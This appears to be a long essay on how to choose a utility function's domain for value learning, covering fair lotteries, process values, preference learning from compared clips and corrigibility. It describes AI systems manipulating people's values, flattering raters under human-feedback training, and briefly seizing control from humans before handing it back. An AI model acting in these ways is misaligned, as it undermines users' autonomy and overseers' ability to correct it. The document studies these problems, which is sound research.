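| No lottery | Patient 1 gets the kidney | Patient 1 gets the kidney |

Harsanyi's argument relies on State Dominance, the condition that one option is at least as good as another overall if its outcome is at least as good in every state. Here the two options have equally good outcomes in both states, so they must be equally good overall. Anyone who thinks the lottery is better has to reject State Dominance or describe the outcomes differently.

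*Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (Machina, 1989) describes a mother who has one treat and two children, a daughter and a son. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she strictly prefers flipping a coin to simply giving it to either one. As with the earlier coin toss between two policies, the expected utility of the flip is the average of the utilities of the two outcomes and can't exceed both, so no utility function on final states can rank the flip above both gifts. A machine with such a function would at best be indifferent between flipping and choosing. If it estimated a utility of 5.01 for giving the treat to the daughter and 5 for giving it to the son, it would give the daughter every treat.

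The usual repair is to record the flip in the outcome. Bradley and Stefánsson cite the philosopher John Broome for this approach: if a lottery is better because it is fair, its outcomes should include the fact that someone got the good by a fair procedure. The mother then has four outcomes to rank instead of two:

| | Daughter gets the treat | Son gets the treat |
|---|---|---|
| After a coin flip | 10 | 10 |
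| Without a coin flip | 7 | 7 |

The flip is now worth 10 and an outright gift is worth 7. These numbers fit a utility function on trajectories, or a reward with one bit of memory that records whether there has been a flip.

The repair also explains the rest of Machina's story. The son loses the flip. As his mother is about to give his sister the treat, he reminds her that she prefers a flip to doing that, and demands another flip. She tells him that he has had his chance. If her preference for flipping concerned only final states, she would have to agree, and agree again each time he lost. Once the outcome includes the first flip, giving his sister the treat is worth 10, and a new flip would be worth no more.

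### When only the chances are fair

The repair relies on an event that the trajectory can record. Suppose the mother unknowingly uses a two-headed coin, and heads means the daughter. The trajectory still contains a flip, a result and a treat, so the utility function gives it 10, although the son never had a chance. Or suppose nobody flips a coin, and the machine hands out the treats using a policy that picks each child with a probability of 50%. If it picks the daughter and its model records only states and actions, the trajectory contains only a gift to her, just as it would if the machine always favoured her. The random policy is then worth the average of the two gifts, so the original problem returns.

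A whole future would include the machine's program and therefore the fact that it randomised. But this repair causes trouble for the theory it was supposed to save. If "the daughter gets the treat by an even chance" is an outcome, the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms require the mother to rank every gamble over outcomes like it. One such gamble has a 90% chance of "the daughter gets it by an even chance" and a 10% chance of "the son gets it by an even chance". Nobody could run it, because anyone who did would be giving the daughter a 90% chance. (Someone in the next room who hears a cheer could be 90% sure that the daughter has won a fair flip, but that is a belief about a flip that has already happened.) Bradley and Stefánsson agree that outcomes need careful description, but warn that this need alone doesn't establish that a consistent description exists.

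Their own solution is to include chances in the domain. In their theory of chance-sensitive utility, people can have preferences about propositions that describe chances, so the mother can value "each child has an even chance" in its own right. Stefánsson (2015), in *Fair Chance and Modal Consequentialism*, extends Jeffrey's decision theory to cover what would have happened otherwise. The daughter's treat can then be worth more because her brother might have got it.

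The value each child places on a chance at the treat could also explain the mother's preference, but only if the two chances together are worth more than the treat itself. If the treat is worth 1 to a child and an even chance of it is worth 0.6, the coin flip provides 1.2 in total and an outright gift only 1. If the children dislike risk and each value the chance at 0.4, the flip provides only 0.8. Bradley and Stefánsson examine rank-dependent utility theory, a well-known alternative to expected utility in which the weight of an outcome depends on its rank among the possible outcomes. They find that it supports the lottery only under specific and seemingly ad hoc assumptions about how the planner's attitudes relate to those of the people affected.

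In *Against Fair Chances*, Eyal argues instead that fairness doesn't apply directly to chances and risks, and that equalising people's prospects has no worth in itself. If he is right, a domain without chances omits nothing that matters for its own sake. The mother's preference for a flip would then need another explanation, such as that flipping prevents a quarrel.

### How finely to describe an outcome

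The economist Amartya Sen introduced terms for this choice of description in 1997. A culmination outcome is the final result alone, while a comprehensive outcome also includes the process that led to it, in particular the act of choosing. In one of Sen's examples, a guest at a garden party sees an especially comfortable chair. He would be delighted if the host insisted that he take it, but he won't rush to it himself. Either way he would end up in the chair, so the culmination outcome is the same, but the comprehensive outcomes differ.

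A utility function on final states normally ranges over culmination outcomes. Trajectories and whole futures can contain comprehensive outcomes if their descriptions include the right details. In the guest's case, the description must include who picked the chair and probably which other chairs were free, because taking the best of several is ruder than taking the only one left.

Comprehensive outcomes are problematic because they can justify almost any choice. *Consequentialism & corrigibility* (Byrnes, 2021) discusses an example by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. A restaurant customer pays a cent to swap a pineapple pizza for a mushroom one, then another cent to swap back, and so on. If he cares which pizza he ends up with, he is wasting his money. But he may not care about pizza and may enjoy making the waiter run back and forth, in which case he is paying for something he wants.

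If theorists may divide outcomes as finely as they like, the axioms of decision theory rule out no sequence of choices. Any behaviour then fits some utility function over whole futures, a point Byrnes takes from Rohin Shah. For example, the function can assign 1 to the history that actually occurs and 0 to every other.

Broome's answer is that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. His example is Maurice, who prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him, and staying at home to Rome because sightseeing bores him. But he chooses mountaineering over staying at home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to refuse. His preferences seem circular. The circularity goes away if "staying at home" and "staying at home after refusing the mountains" are different outcomes, but by Broome's rule Maurice may distinguish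 them only if it is rational to care about the difference.

In the shelf example, a shelf that keeps a promise and a shelf that breaks one pass this test. A shelf put up while a dog was barking next door and one put up just after it stopped don't, unless some further detail makes the barking relevant. The pizza customer is a harder case because the answer depends on whether it can be rational to want to tease a waiter, and the axioms can't settle that. Broome's rule gives the axioms content again only once someone has decided which preferences are rational.

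### Why choosing the domain is a normative judgement

A designer who chooses the utility function's domain applies Broome's test, whether or not she means to. If she leaves promises out of the state, the machine will give no weight to whether people keep them. If she leaves out chances, its choices will match Eyal's view rather than Diamond's.

The modeler could reply that every model simplifies and hers is only an approximation. That is a good reply for many tasks, because the omission makes little difference. But she has to judge the value of what she left out before she can call the omission small. A machine that breaks all of a person's promises may still perform respectably on average if the person rarely makes any, and someone has to decide whether that is good enough.

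A better defence is that the designer doesn't have to choose a single domain. The machine could start with hypotheses from several domains, give each a probability, and update those probabilities as it observes the woman's behaviour. A prior on the richest domain can include every hypothesis from the poorer ones.

The set of all utility functions over trajectories is too broad. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who buys ten apples and then two oranges. This person may value an apple more than an orange, but a utility function that gives 1 to exactly this sequence of purchases would explain them too. Without restrictions on the functions' structure, the purchases can't rule out the absurd one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore recommend more structured representations, such as reward machines and temporal logics, which are formal languages for conditions like "at some point"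 and "never again".

A learner that keeps several domains open therefore needs a prior that favours some functions over others. It could apply Broome's test by giving a low probability to any function that separates outcomes no reasonable person would separate, which would make the normative judgement part of the prior.

The probability of each domain matters as well. Suppose the machine gives probability $q$ to the woman's real function and the rest to a function on which a hand-built shelf is worth 6 and a machine-built one 8, whatever she promised. After a promise, the calculation is the same as for a machine that is unsure whether she promised, so it leaves the shelf to her only if $q$ is above one sixth. Below that, it breaks the promise even though it gave the right function some probability. But this threshold assumes that the two functions share a scale, and a von Neumann–Morgenstern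 utility function has no fixed unit. Multiplying the woman's real function by ten doesn't change the preferences it represents, but it lowers the threshold to about 2%. Someone therefore has to decide how much a point on one function is worth in points on the other.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want to do more than enrich the domain. They argue that people construct their preferences from values. People first evaluate the options using concepts such as helpfulness or honesty, then weigh these evaluations against one another as far as they can, and then decide. Sometimes the weighing fails. For example, a person choosing between a democratic country where she risks severe poverty and a prosperous one without political freedom might find that neither is better and that they aren't equally good. A utility function can't represent this because it gives each option a number, and two numbers are either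 equal or one is larger.

They accept learned rewards for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people are usually willing to trade one value against another. For a general assistant, they propose aiming instead for the normative ideal of a good assistant, under standards that the people affected have agreed on. Someone would still have to decide whether a good assistant takes over a job that its user has promised to do herself.

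### When the path changes the person

So far the woman's values have stayed the same throughout the evening. If the machine can change them, it is also unclear whether her original utility function or her new one should rank a trajectory on which they change.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this with a modified Markov decision process in which the machine's actions can change a person's cognitive state $\theta$, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. A trajectory $\xi$ records $\theta$, the physical state and the action at every step. The same step can therefore receive different rewards under the person's earlier and later values. A designer has to choose a utility function $U(\xi)$ that determines which values count. Carroll and colleagues point out that adding $\theta$ to the state doesn't resolve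 this. The model then contains what the person wants at each moment, but not which of those wants should have authority.

Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, to whom a machine can show conspiracy theories. Bob initially rates this at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates it at 100. If Bob's values at each step determine that step's reward, three steps of conspiracy theories earn $-100 + 100 + 100 = 100$, which is better than leaving him alone. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for a simple class of cases with one possible, irreversible change of values. If the changed person would receive a higher average reward in the long run, then over a long enough period this way of scoring always gives the machine an incentive to cause the change.

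They compare eight objectives, which we can try on the shelf example. The woman has promised, and this time the model records it. In step 1 the machine can either leave her alone or spend the afternoon talking her out of her scruples, which is worth −1 by both her old and her new values. In step 2 it can build the shelf or leave it to her. The numbers for step 2 are:

| | She builds it by hand | The machine builds it |
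|---|---|---|
| Original values | 10 | 0 |
| Values after the talk | 5 | 15 |

The objectives have the following results. The last column gives the main weakness that Carroll and colleagues find in each.

| Objective | Whose values count | What the machine does | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Hers at each step | Persuades her and builds it (14, compared with 10) | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
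| Final reward | Hers at the end | Persuades her and builds it (14, compared with 10) | Ignores what she wanted before |
| Initial reward | Hers at the start | Leaves the shelf to her | Can lock in old values |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had without the machine | Leaves the shelf to her | Gives up on helping her values improve |
| Constrained real-time reward | Hers at each step, with any influence on them forbidden | Leaves the shelf to her | May permit little beyond inaction |
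| Myopic reward | Hers now, ignoring later steps | Leaves the shelf to her, since the talk costs 1 now | Less capable, and can still influence her |
| Privileged reward | Those the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer | Someone has to choose the values |
| ParetoUD | All those she could come to have | Leaves the shelf to her | May permit only inaction |

ParetoUD requires a policy to be at least as good as inaction according to every set of values the person could reach. Among the policies that pass, it chooses one that no other policy beats by some of these values without scoring lower by others. In the shelf example, inaction scores 10 by the woman's original values and every other policy scores less, so only inaction passes. With privileged reward, if the designer prefers the values she would have after the talk, the machine builds the shelf without trying to persuade her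 first, because the talk would lower the score by 1.

A machine that uses a person's initial values can still have a reason to influence that person. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a character called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. According to his initial values, the machine should encourage him. Once he is a poet, he hates it and rates each further step at −10, but his initial values still imply that the machine should keep him at it.

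A shorter planning horizon isn't a reliable fix either. It can remove the machine's incentive to convert Bob, because the reward comes after the horizon ends. But a machine that plans only one step ahead will show people clickbait, which gets more reward now but loses their trust later. With a longer horizon, the machine would take that loss into account.

These objectives resemble current practice more than one might expect. Recommender systems trained on clicks come close to real-time reward, because users click according to what they want at that moment. Carroll and colleagues compare the standard way of training language models on human feedback to final reward, since people rate an answer after reading it. This gives the model a reason to influence their judgement, for example by flattery. (They stress that these correspondences involve simplifications.)

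The numbers alone can't determine which objective is right. Carroll and colleagues note that a different story with the same mathematical structure as Bob's can make the influence seem desirable. In the shelf example, suppose the woman's scruples are an anxious compulsion to do every household job herself, and the talk is therapy she would later be grateful for. Persuading her then seems like help, even though the numbers in the table are the same.

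She may also object to the persuasion itself, whatever values she ends up with. This is a process value about consent. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their reward functions can't express it explicitly, because those functions evaluate actions and physical states but not changes from one set of values to another. A function $U(\xi)$ could in principle include such an objection, since the trajectory records each change in $\theta$. Carroll and colleagues doubt that any single definition of optimal behaviour will work when values change, but they are cautiously optimistic about acceptable behaviour, because people often help one another without such a definition.

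### Staying in charge throughout

Byrnes discusses a process value that people might hold about AI systems in general, namely that humans stay in charge of them. He calls an AI corrigible if people can shut it off or change its goals without the AI trying to stop them, and if it doesn't try to get itself shut off. He doubts that any utility function over future states alone can produce this behaviour. Such a function could favour futures in which "the humans will ultimately wind up in control", but an AI could achieve that by taking power from people now and returning it much later. Byrnes wants the requirement to be that "the humans will remain in control", which also covers the time in between.

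Byrnes proposes an AI that rates each plan on two criteria, such as whether there will eventually be lots of paperclips and whether humans remain in control, and picks a plan that does well on both. He argues that such an AI wouldn't plan to remove the second criterion from its program, because that plan would do badly on human control. He admits that an AI that cares only about future paperclips would produce more of them. Byrnes originally called the alternative to preferences over future states "preferences over trajectories", but changed this to "any other kind of preference" because readers found it confusing. The original term can suggest a narrow class, but almost any preference about what happens fits it.

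One commenter replied that earlier research on corrigibility hadn't been limited to preferences over future states. One paper defined rewards on histories, another defined utility on sequences of an action, an observation and another action, and a third gave a reward at every step. Byrnes accepted the correction but maintained that some leading researchers still expect powerful AI systems to care purely about long-term results. If the commenter is right, the difficulties in that earlier research can't all have come from defining utility only over future states.

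Another commenter told Byrnes to write down "the humans remain in control" as mathematics for a toy environment, and suspected that most of the work was still to be done. A very simple version is easy enough. Let $c_t$ be 1 if humans are in control at step $t$ and 0 otherwise. Over ten steps, suppose one AI never takes control, while another takes it for steps 4 to 6 and then gives it back:

| Measure | Never takes control | Takes control for three steps |
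|---|---|---|
| Final state, $c_{10}$ | 1 | 1 |
| Sum, $\sum_t c_t$ | 10 | 7 |
| Minimum, $\min_t c_t$ | 1 | 0 |

The final state can't distinguish the two, but an ordinary sum of rewards on states can. With the sum, the AI would take control for three steps if this earned it more than 3 points' worth of paperclips. The minimum penalises one step without human control as heavily as nine, so it protects better against brief takeovers. But once humans have lost control for one step, the minimum stays at 0, and the AI has no reason to return control.

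Both measures also take $c_t$ as given. If an AI has persuaded everyone to agree with it, and they could still switch it off but no longer want to, it isn't obvious whether $c_t$ should be 1 or 0. Byrnes expects an AI to learn the concept of human control from books and videos, much as people learn concepts, and considers it an open question what would happen in strange situations where the concept no longer clearly applies.

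## What human choices and comparisons can reveal about the domain

So far we have assumed we know the woman's utilities and asked which domain can represent them. A machine has to learn them from only her behaviour and her answers to questions, including the fact that promises matter to her. In one common kind of question, a person watches two short recordings of behaviour and says which is better.

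### Learning from compared clips

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, made this method work with deep neural networks. People watched pairs of clips from simulated robots and Atari games, each one to two seconds long. They picked the better clip, called a tie or declined to compare. From these answers, a network learned a reward $\hat r$ for each observation $o$ and action $a$, and the agent trained to collect as much of that reward as possible. The method assumes that the probability of preferring clip 1 to clip 2 is

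$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t,a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t,a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o^2_t,a^2_t)}$$

The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, turns pairwise comparisons into scores, much as chess ratings do. If one clip's total score is 2 points higher than another's, the model predicts that people will prefer it 88% of the time. Scores learned this way were good enough to teach a simulated robot to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to make.

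The sum in the formula is an assumption. Christiano and colleagues mention in footnotes that the rewards could be discounted or depend on the whole sequence of observations. They chose the clip length to save labelling time. Longer clips were more informative per clip but less informative per frame, so they used the shortest length at which viewing time grew in proportion to length.

Newer methods often still sum rewards over steps. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) and *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also collect people's reasons for their choices, but they still score a clip by combining rewards for single steps. A reason such as "she had promised" would be very informative, but a reward on states and actions can't use it if the state doesn't record the promise.

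*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) compares whole trajectories instead of short segments to reduce errors from a wrong model of human preferences. It still scores each trajectory by its discounted sum of rewards. The experiments use labels simulated with the Bradley–Terry formula, so the results can't show whether people judge trajectories by that sum.

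### What the clips hide in the shelf example

If the woman makes her promise at breakfast and somebody builds the shelf in the evening, no two-second clip contains both events. A recording of the whole day would contain both, but a sum of rewards on the machine's states still couldn't represent how the two events interact.

Suppose she makes a promise in half the cases, and the machine ignores the promises. If she scores each result, the machine estimates a hand-built shelf at $(10+6)/2 = 8$ and a machine-built one at $(0+8)/2 = 4$. It therefore always leaves the job to her, which is worth 8 on average. A machine that took account of the promise would leave the job to her after a promise and build the shelf itself otherwise, for an average of $(10+8)/2 = 9$.

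Comparisons can lead to a worse mistake. Suppose each pair of clips shows the same evening, once with her building the shelf and once with the machine building it. She remembers whether she promised and chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula with her real utilities. After a promise, she almost always picks the hand-built clip. Otherwise she picks it 12% of the time. The machine sees only the overall share:

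| Evenings with a promise | Average utility, hand-built | Average utility, machine-built | She picks the hand-built clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 | 4 | 56% |
| 40% | 7.6 | 4.8 | 47% |

In the second row, the machine concludes that she slightly prefers machine-built shelves, so it builds all of them. This is worth 4.8 on average, compared with 7.6 for leaving every shelf to her and 8.8 for keeping track of promises. A comparison shows only which option she prefers. She is already almost certain to prefer a kept promise, so the strength of that preference barely affects the share, and the many mild preferences outweigh the few strong ones.

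More labels of the same kind would only make the 47% figure more precise. As in inverse reward design, they can't reveal a function that the prior excludes.

### Summed reward, regret and expected continuation

Evidence also suggests that people don't judge clips by their summed reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes a task in which an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. One two-step clip contains only optimal moves, and another contains only suboptimal ones. Both total −2, so people would be indifferent if they judged by summed reward, but most would presumably prefer the optimal moves.

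Knox and colleagues propose that people judge by regret, which measures how far a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. Let $V^*(s)$ be the total reward that an optimal agent can expect from state $s$ onwards. If actions have predictable effects, then

$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \left[\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\right]$$

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice between Partial Trajectories*, compare summed reward and regret with a third score, the bootstrapped return. This is the summed reward plus the person's own estimate of the reward still to come, which may be wrong. (They write regret with the opposite sign and call it cumulative advantage.)

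The scores differ in the shelf example even if the state includes the promise. Suppose all the reward comes in step 2 and both steps have full weight:

| Score | Step 1 only: promise or no promise | Step 2 only: hand-built after a promise, or machine-built without one |
|---|---|---|
| Summed reward | 0 or 0 | 10 or 8 |
| Negative regret | 0 or −2 | 0 or 0 |
| Bootstrapped return | 10 or 8 | 10 or 8 |

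If she judges by regret, she is indifferent between the two clips of step 2, because each shows the right choice in its situation.

Knox and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to compare clips from a delivery game. Reaching the destination earned 50 points and hitting a sheep lost 50. Each move lost 1 or 2 points depending on the road surface, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. Regret predicted the workers' choices better than summed reward did, and the rewards learned with regret led to better policies. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that the change in expected return over a clip also fits human data better than summed reward does.

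People seem to consider what a clip leads to. Christiano and colleagues saw signs of this in the racing game Enduro, where human labellers tended to reward any progress towards passing another car. Marklund and Van Roy cite the earlier robotics results as further support. But the most striking of those results, in which agents did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward, came from simulated labels that compared summed rewards, so it reflects how the network learns rather than how people judge.

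None of this shows whether people's values are path-dependent. In the delivery game, the researchers set the rewards in advance, and the state is just the agent's location. Even the coins stay in place after the agent passes over them. All three scores also start from a reward on single steps. Marklund and Van Roy assume as an axiom that such a reward expresses the person's preferences over infinite futures.

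A machine that uses the wrong score can badly misjudge what the woman values. Suppose she compares clips of step 1 by what they lead to, and prefers the clip with the promise by 2 points because she expects to keep the promise. A machine that assumes summed reward will infer that making a promise is worth 2 in itself. If it has also inferred that she slightly prefers machine-built shelves, the plan it rates highest is to encourage her to promise and then build the shelf itself, which is the one combination she values at 0.

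Bootstrapped return avoids a similar confusion about beliefs. In an example from Marklund and Van Roy, a person wants an agent to reach a treasure quickly. She prefers a clip in which it moves to the left edge of a grid because she wrongly believes it will reappear on the right, near the treasure. A machine that uses regret and assumes she knows the grid will infer that she values the left edge, while one that uses bootstrapped return can attribute her preference to her estimate of what comes next. Marklund and Van Roy prove that, under their axioms, the reward part of this model matches her real preferences even if her beliefs are false. In the shelf example, the state would also need to record the promise, or the estimate would have to be the same whether or not a promise had been made.

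Even when people do judge by summed reward, perfectly consistent answers can reveal too little. Knox and colleagues describe a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble with an even chance of winning 11 or losing 10. People comparing the three outcomes would rank the win first and the loss last whether the win was worth 11 or 9, but the gamble is worth taking only if the win is worth more than 10. Noise-free comparisons of the woman's four evenings would likewise reveal their order but not the sizes of her utilities, which the machine needs when it is uncertain whether she promised.

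Language models are a partial exception to the problem of short clips. Knox and colleagues point out that the best-known applications use segments of a single step. That step is typically a whole answer, judged together with the text before it. The reward can therefore depend on a promise made earlier in the conversation, but not on a promise missing from the text.

### Beliefs about what the agent can do

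What happens after a clip depends on how competent the agent is. The regret model assumes that people imagine an optimal agent. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) question this assumption in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*. In their example, a car can drive along a cliff edge or take a longer, safer road. A viewer who expects perfect driving will prefer the cliff road, but the trained car may go over the edge if it drives imperfectly.

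The researchers tested whether such beliefs affect people's choices. One group first watched a simulated car drive safely, a second watched it drift between lanes and crash, and a control group saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of new clips. All showed legal driving, but one clip in each pair was faster and the other more cautious. Of 259 recruits, 146 passed the quality checks, and the researchers randomly removed eight of those to leave 46 in each group.

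People who had seen the crashes preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen the safe car ($p = 0.015$). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31 on a scale where 0 means no difference between the groups and 1 means no overlap. Neither group differed significantly from the control group. The analysis used only answers that participants gave with extremely high confidence, so it provides little evidence about hesitant judgements.

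Dandekar and colleagues also simulated the consequences in a small grid with cliffs, where some agents made random moves. When half of an agent's moves were random, labels from a simulated person who knew this led to an average return of −7.36, compared with −8.45 for labels from one who expected perfect control. Accurate beliefs about the agent usually helped, but when 10% of moves were random, labels that assumed perfect control did better (3.11 compared with 1.47).

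Someone's preference between clips can therefore depend on how competent they think the agent is. If the woman prefers the clip in which she builds the shelf, she may want to keep a promise, or she may expect the machine to drill crooked holes.

### Reward models that read the whole clip

Some methods let the reward depend on more than the current step. One is Preference Transformer (2023), which scores a clip by a weighted sum of rewards, according to *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (Verma and Metcalf, 2024). A transformer, a neural network that processes a whole sequence, computes both the rewards and the weights.

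Such a model can represent the woman's table of utilities. Suppose the reward is 0 in step 1 and 10 for building the shelf either way, and the weight on step 2 depends on the whole evening. The model reproduces her four utilities if the weights for the two ways of building the shelf are 1 and 0 after a promise, and 0.6 and 0.8 without one.

*Preference Transformer* reported that its method solved several control tasks using real human labels, where earlier methods failed. The more recent *PrefMoE* (2026) takes it as established that human preferences are often non-Markovian and depend on the consistency of a whole trajectory. Both are reasons to use history-sensitive models, but a trained agent's success is only indirect evidence about why people chose as they did.

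A better fit to human labels can have other explanations too. One is that the state is incomplete. A single frame of Pong doesn't show which way the ball is moving, and Christiano and colleagues gave their Atari reward model the last four observations instead of one. A reward that uses earlier frames may fit better only because they show the ball's direction, not because people care about the past. Another explanation is that labellers disagree. *PrefMoE*, which was designed for this case, criticises earlier methods for fitting one reward model as if all the labels came from a single consistent source. If one person always prefers hand-built shelves and another always prefers machine-built ones, their pooled labels can look like the choices of one person who keeps promises.

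Even a history-sensitive model must assign credit to particular moments. Verma and Metcalf observe that many reward functions can give the preferred clip a higher total but score new behaviour differently. Their method assigns more of the reward to the steps that best help a world model predict what happens next. On simulated tasks with known rewards, it recovered 15% to 20% more reward on average than earlier methods. But the promise doesn't help predict how the planks and screws will behave, so this method would probably assign it little of the reward.

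### When memory and experience disagree

In 1993 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues asked people to hold a hand in painfully cold water on two occasions. The short trial lasted 60 seconds, at 14°C. The long trial repeated those 60 seconds and added another 30, during which the water gradually warmed to 15°C. The extra 30 seconds were still painful, though less so for most people. When asked which trial they would repeat, a significant majority chose the long one.

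If the value of a trial is the sum of its moments, choosing the longer trial implies that its extra 30 seconds are good, because the trials are otherwise the same. A machine that learned from these comparisons with that assumption would offer people more cold water, even though the participants' ratings at the time showed that the extra seconds hurt.

A utility function on trajectories can fit the choices. Suppose a trial's discomfort is the average of its worst and final moments. If the cold water rates 8 throughout the short trial, and the long trial peaks at 8 but ends at 6, the short trial scores 8 and the long one 7. Kahneman and his colleagues concluded that the worst and final moments often dominate people's memories of pain, and that duration matters little.

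The choices alone can't show whether people care about how an experience ends or want less pain but remember the pain inaccurately. A helpful machine should offer the long trial in the first case and the short one in the second. More generally, to infer what someone wants from what they do, a machine needs a theory of how that person's wants lead to their actions, including their mistakes.

### A utility function for any behaviour

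The vacuity argument is that a machine can explain anything if neither the theory nor the utility function is restricted. The function mentioned earlier, which gives 1 to what actually happened and 0 to everything else, fits whatever the woman does, so the claim that she has a utility function predicts nothing.

A natural reply is that a sensible prior penalises functions that each reward exactly one sequence of choices. Suppose the machine watches the woman choose who builds the shelf on ten evenings, five of them with a promise. There are $2^{10}$, or 1,024, possible sequences, and so 1,024 such functions. If they share half of the prior equally and her real function has the other half, the one that fits her choices has a prior probability of about 0.0005. If she builds by hand on exactly the evenings when she has made a promise, the Bradley–Terry formula gives her choices a probability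 of about 0.53 under her real function. The machine should therefore favour the real function by about 540 to 1. The single-sequence function that fits her choices also makes no prediction about the eleventh evening.

That defeats a function that merely lists past choices, but a rule is shorter than a list. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider a machine that already knows the person's policy $\pi$, meaning what she would do in every state. They define a reward

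$$R_\pi(s,a) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a = \pi(s)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

This reward is defined on states and actions, so restricting the domain to single steps doesn't remove the problem. If her policy depends on a promise, the state has to include the promise. In the shelf example, the function rewards her for following the rule "build by hand after a promise, otherwise leave it to the machine". The function is about as simple as the rule, and it correctly predicts her choices on new evenings.

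A machine that acts on it can still make mistakes. If the machine assigns probability $p$ to there being a promise, a hand-built shelf is worth $p$ and a machine-built one $1-p$, so it takes over the job whenever $p$ is below one half. Her real utilities justify taking over only when $p$ is below one sixth. At $p = 1/3$, for example, the machine takes over, even though that is worth 5.3 to her and leaving the job to her is worth 7.3.

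Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes both a reward and a planner, the process that turns the reward into behaviour. They show that several absurd explanations are about as simple as any that fits:

- She wants nothing, and acts by a fixed rule.
- She wants to follow her rule, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
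- She wants to violate her rule, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Every sensible explanation of her choices also has an opposite that is about as simple, in which her preferences are reversed and she is as bad at satisfying them as she seems good at it in the sensible explanation. For example, she might hate keeping promises and keep them by mistake every time.

More varied environments don't help here, because the machine in this argument already has a full description of what she would do in all of them. Earlier results show that watching someone in enough environments can reveal their reward up to its zero point and scale, but those results assume that the person acts optimally. Variation therefore helps a machine that starts with a roughly correct theory of her mistakes, but not one that has to learn that theory from the same behaviour.

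The conclusion depends partly on the programming language, which affects a program's length. Armstrong and Mindermann need the language to be reasonable in a sense they can't fully define. They also conjecture that every sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, and support this by pointing out how much detail an account of human biases needs. They still see hope for the task. People often agree about what others want and when others act irrationally, so they must share assumptions that go beyond a preference for simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and want to find a minimal set that a machine could use.

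Restricting the utility function directly is difficult. A commenter on *What are we assuming about utility functions?*, an essay about utility in AI safety, considers three restrictions on the claim that an AI maximises some utility function. Requiring low complexity would exclude human values, which are complex. Restricting the function to states of the world would exclude values about entire histories, such as the wish that past suffering had never happened. Requiring that humans can comprehend the function could exclude an AI that extrapolates the values of an octopus, since the result might be very alien to us.

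### Separating a process value from a belief about results

If we assume that people roughly act on what they want and believe, experiments can separate explanations that everyday behaviour leaves mixed up. Suppose the woman promises only when the shelf will hold heavy books above her daughter's bed. Here are two explanations of why she builds those shelves herself:

- She cares about the promise, and her utilities are those in the original table.
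- She doesn't care about the promise, but believes that 30% of the machine's shelves fall down. A hand-built shelf is worth 6 and a sound machine-built one 8, and a fall above the bed costs 40.

Under the second explanation, letting the machine build a shelf above the bed is worth $8 - 0.3 \times 40 = -4$, which is 10 less than building it by hand. The first explanation gives the same difference. If a fall does no damage elsewhere in the room, both explanations also give the machine an advantage of 2 on evenings without a promise. They therefore predict the same choices, however many evenings the machine observes.

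The machine could now build shelves in the garage until she believes that only 2% of them fall. If her concern was safety, a machine-built shelf above the bed is now worth $8 - 0.02 \times 40 = 7.2$, and she should usually hand the job over. She should start to prefer the machine when her estimate drops below 5%. If her concern was the promise, she should keep building by hand. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, she still builds by hand about 23% of the time if the safety explanation is right, and almost always if the promise explanation is right. Three hand-built shelves in a row would therefore favour the promise explanation by about 80 to 1. Dandekar and colleagues have shown that one video can shift people's beliefs about an agent, but someone running this experiment should also ask her how many shelves she expects to fall.

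Compared clips could test for path dependence more directly. Show every viewer the same two endings, one with a hand-built shelf and one with an identical machine-built shelf, and tell them that both have passed a load test. Randomly assign half of the viewers to see the promise first, and the other half a conversation about the weather. Each viewer sees the same opening before both endings, so under summed reward it cancels out, and the share who choose the hand-built shelf should be the same in both groups. The woman's utilities predict almost 100% after the promise and 12% without it. Real differences would probably be smaller. To detect a difference between 60% and 40% in four out of five such experiments, the researchers would need about 100 viewers per group. (They would also have to check that the viewers and the machine mean the same thing by a promise.)

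If the promise does make a difference, it may still matter only because of its results, such as the woman's daughter finding out that it was broken. A researcher could ask what the woman would do if her daughter were certain never to learn who built the shelf. Under the utilities given earlier for whole futures, a kept promise is worth 10 and a secretly broken one 3, so she would still build it by hand. Someone who cared only about the daughter's trust would let the machine do it. But a hypothetical answer is weaker evidence than an actual choice, because she may be unable to imagine such certainty or may want to appear honest.

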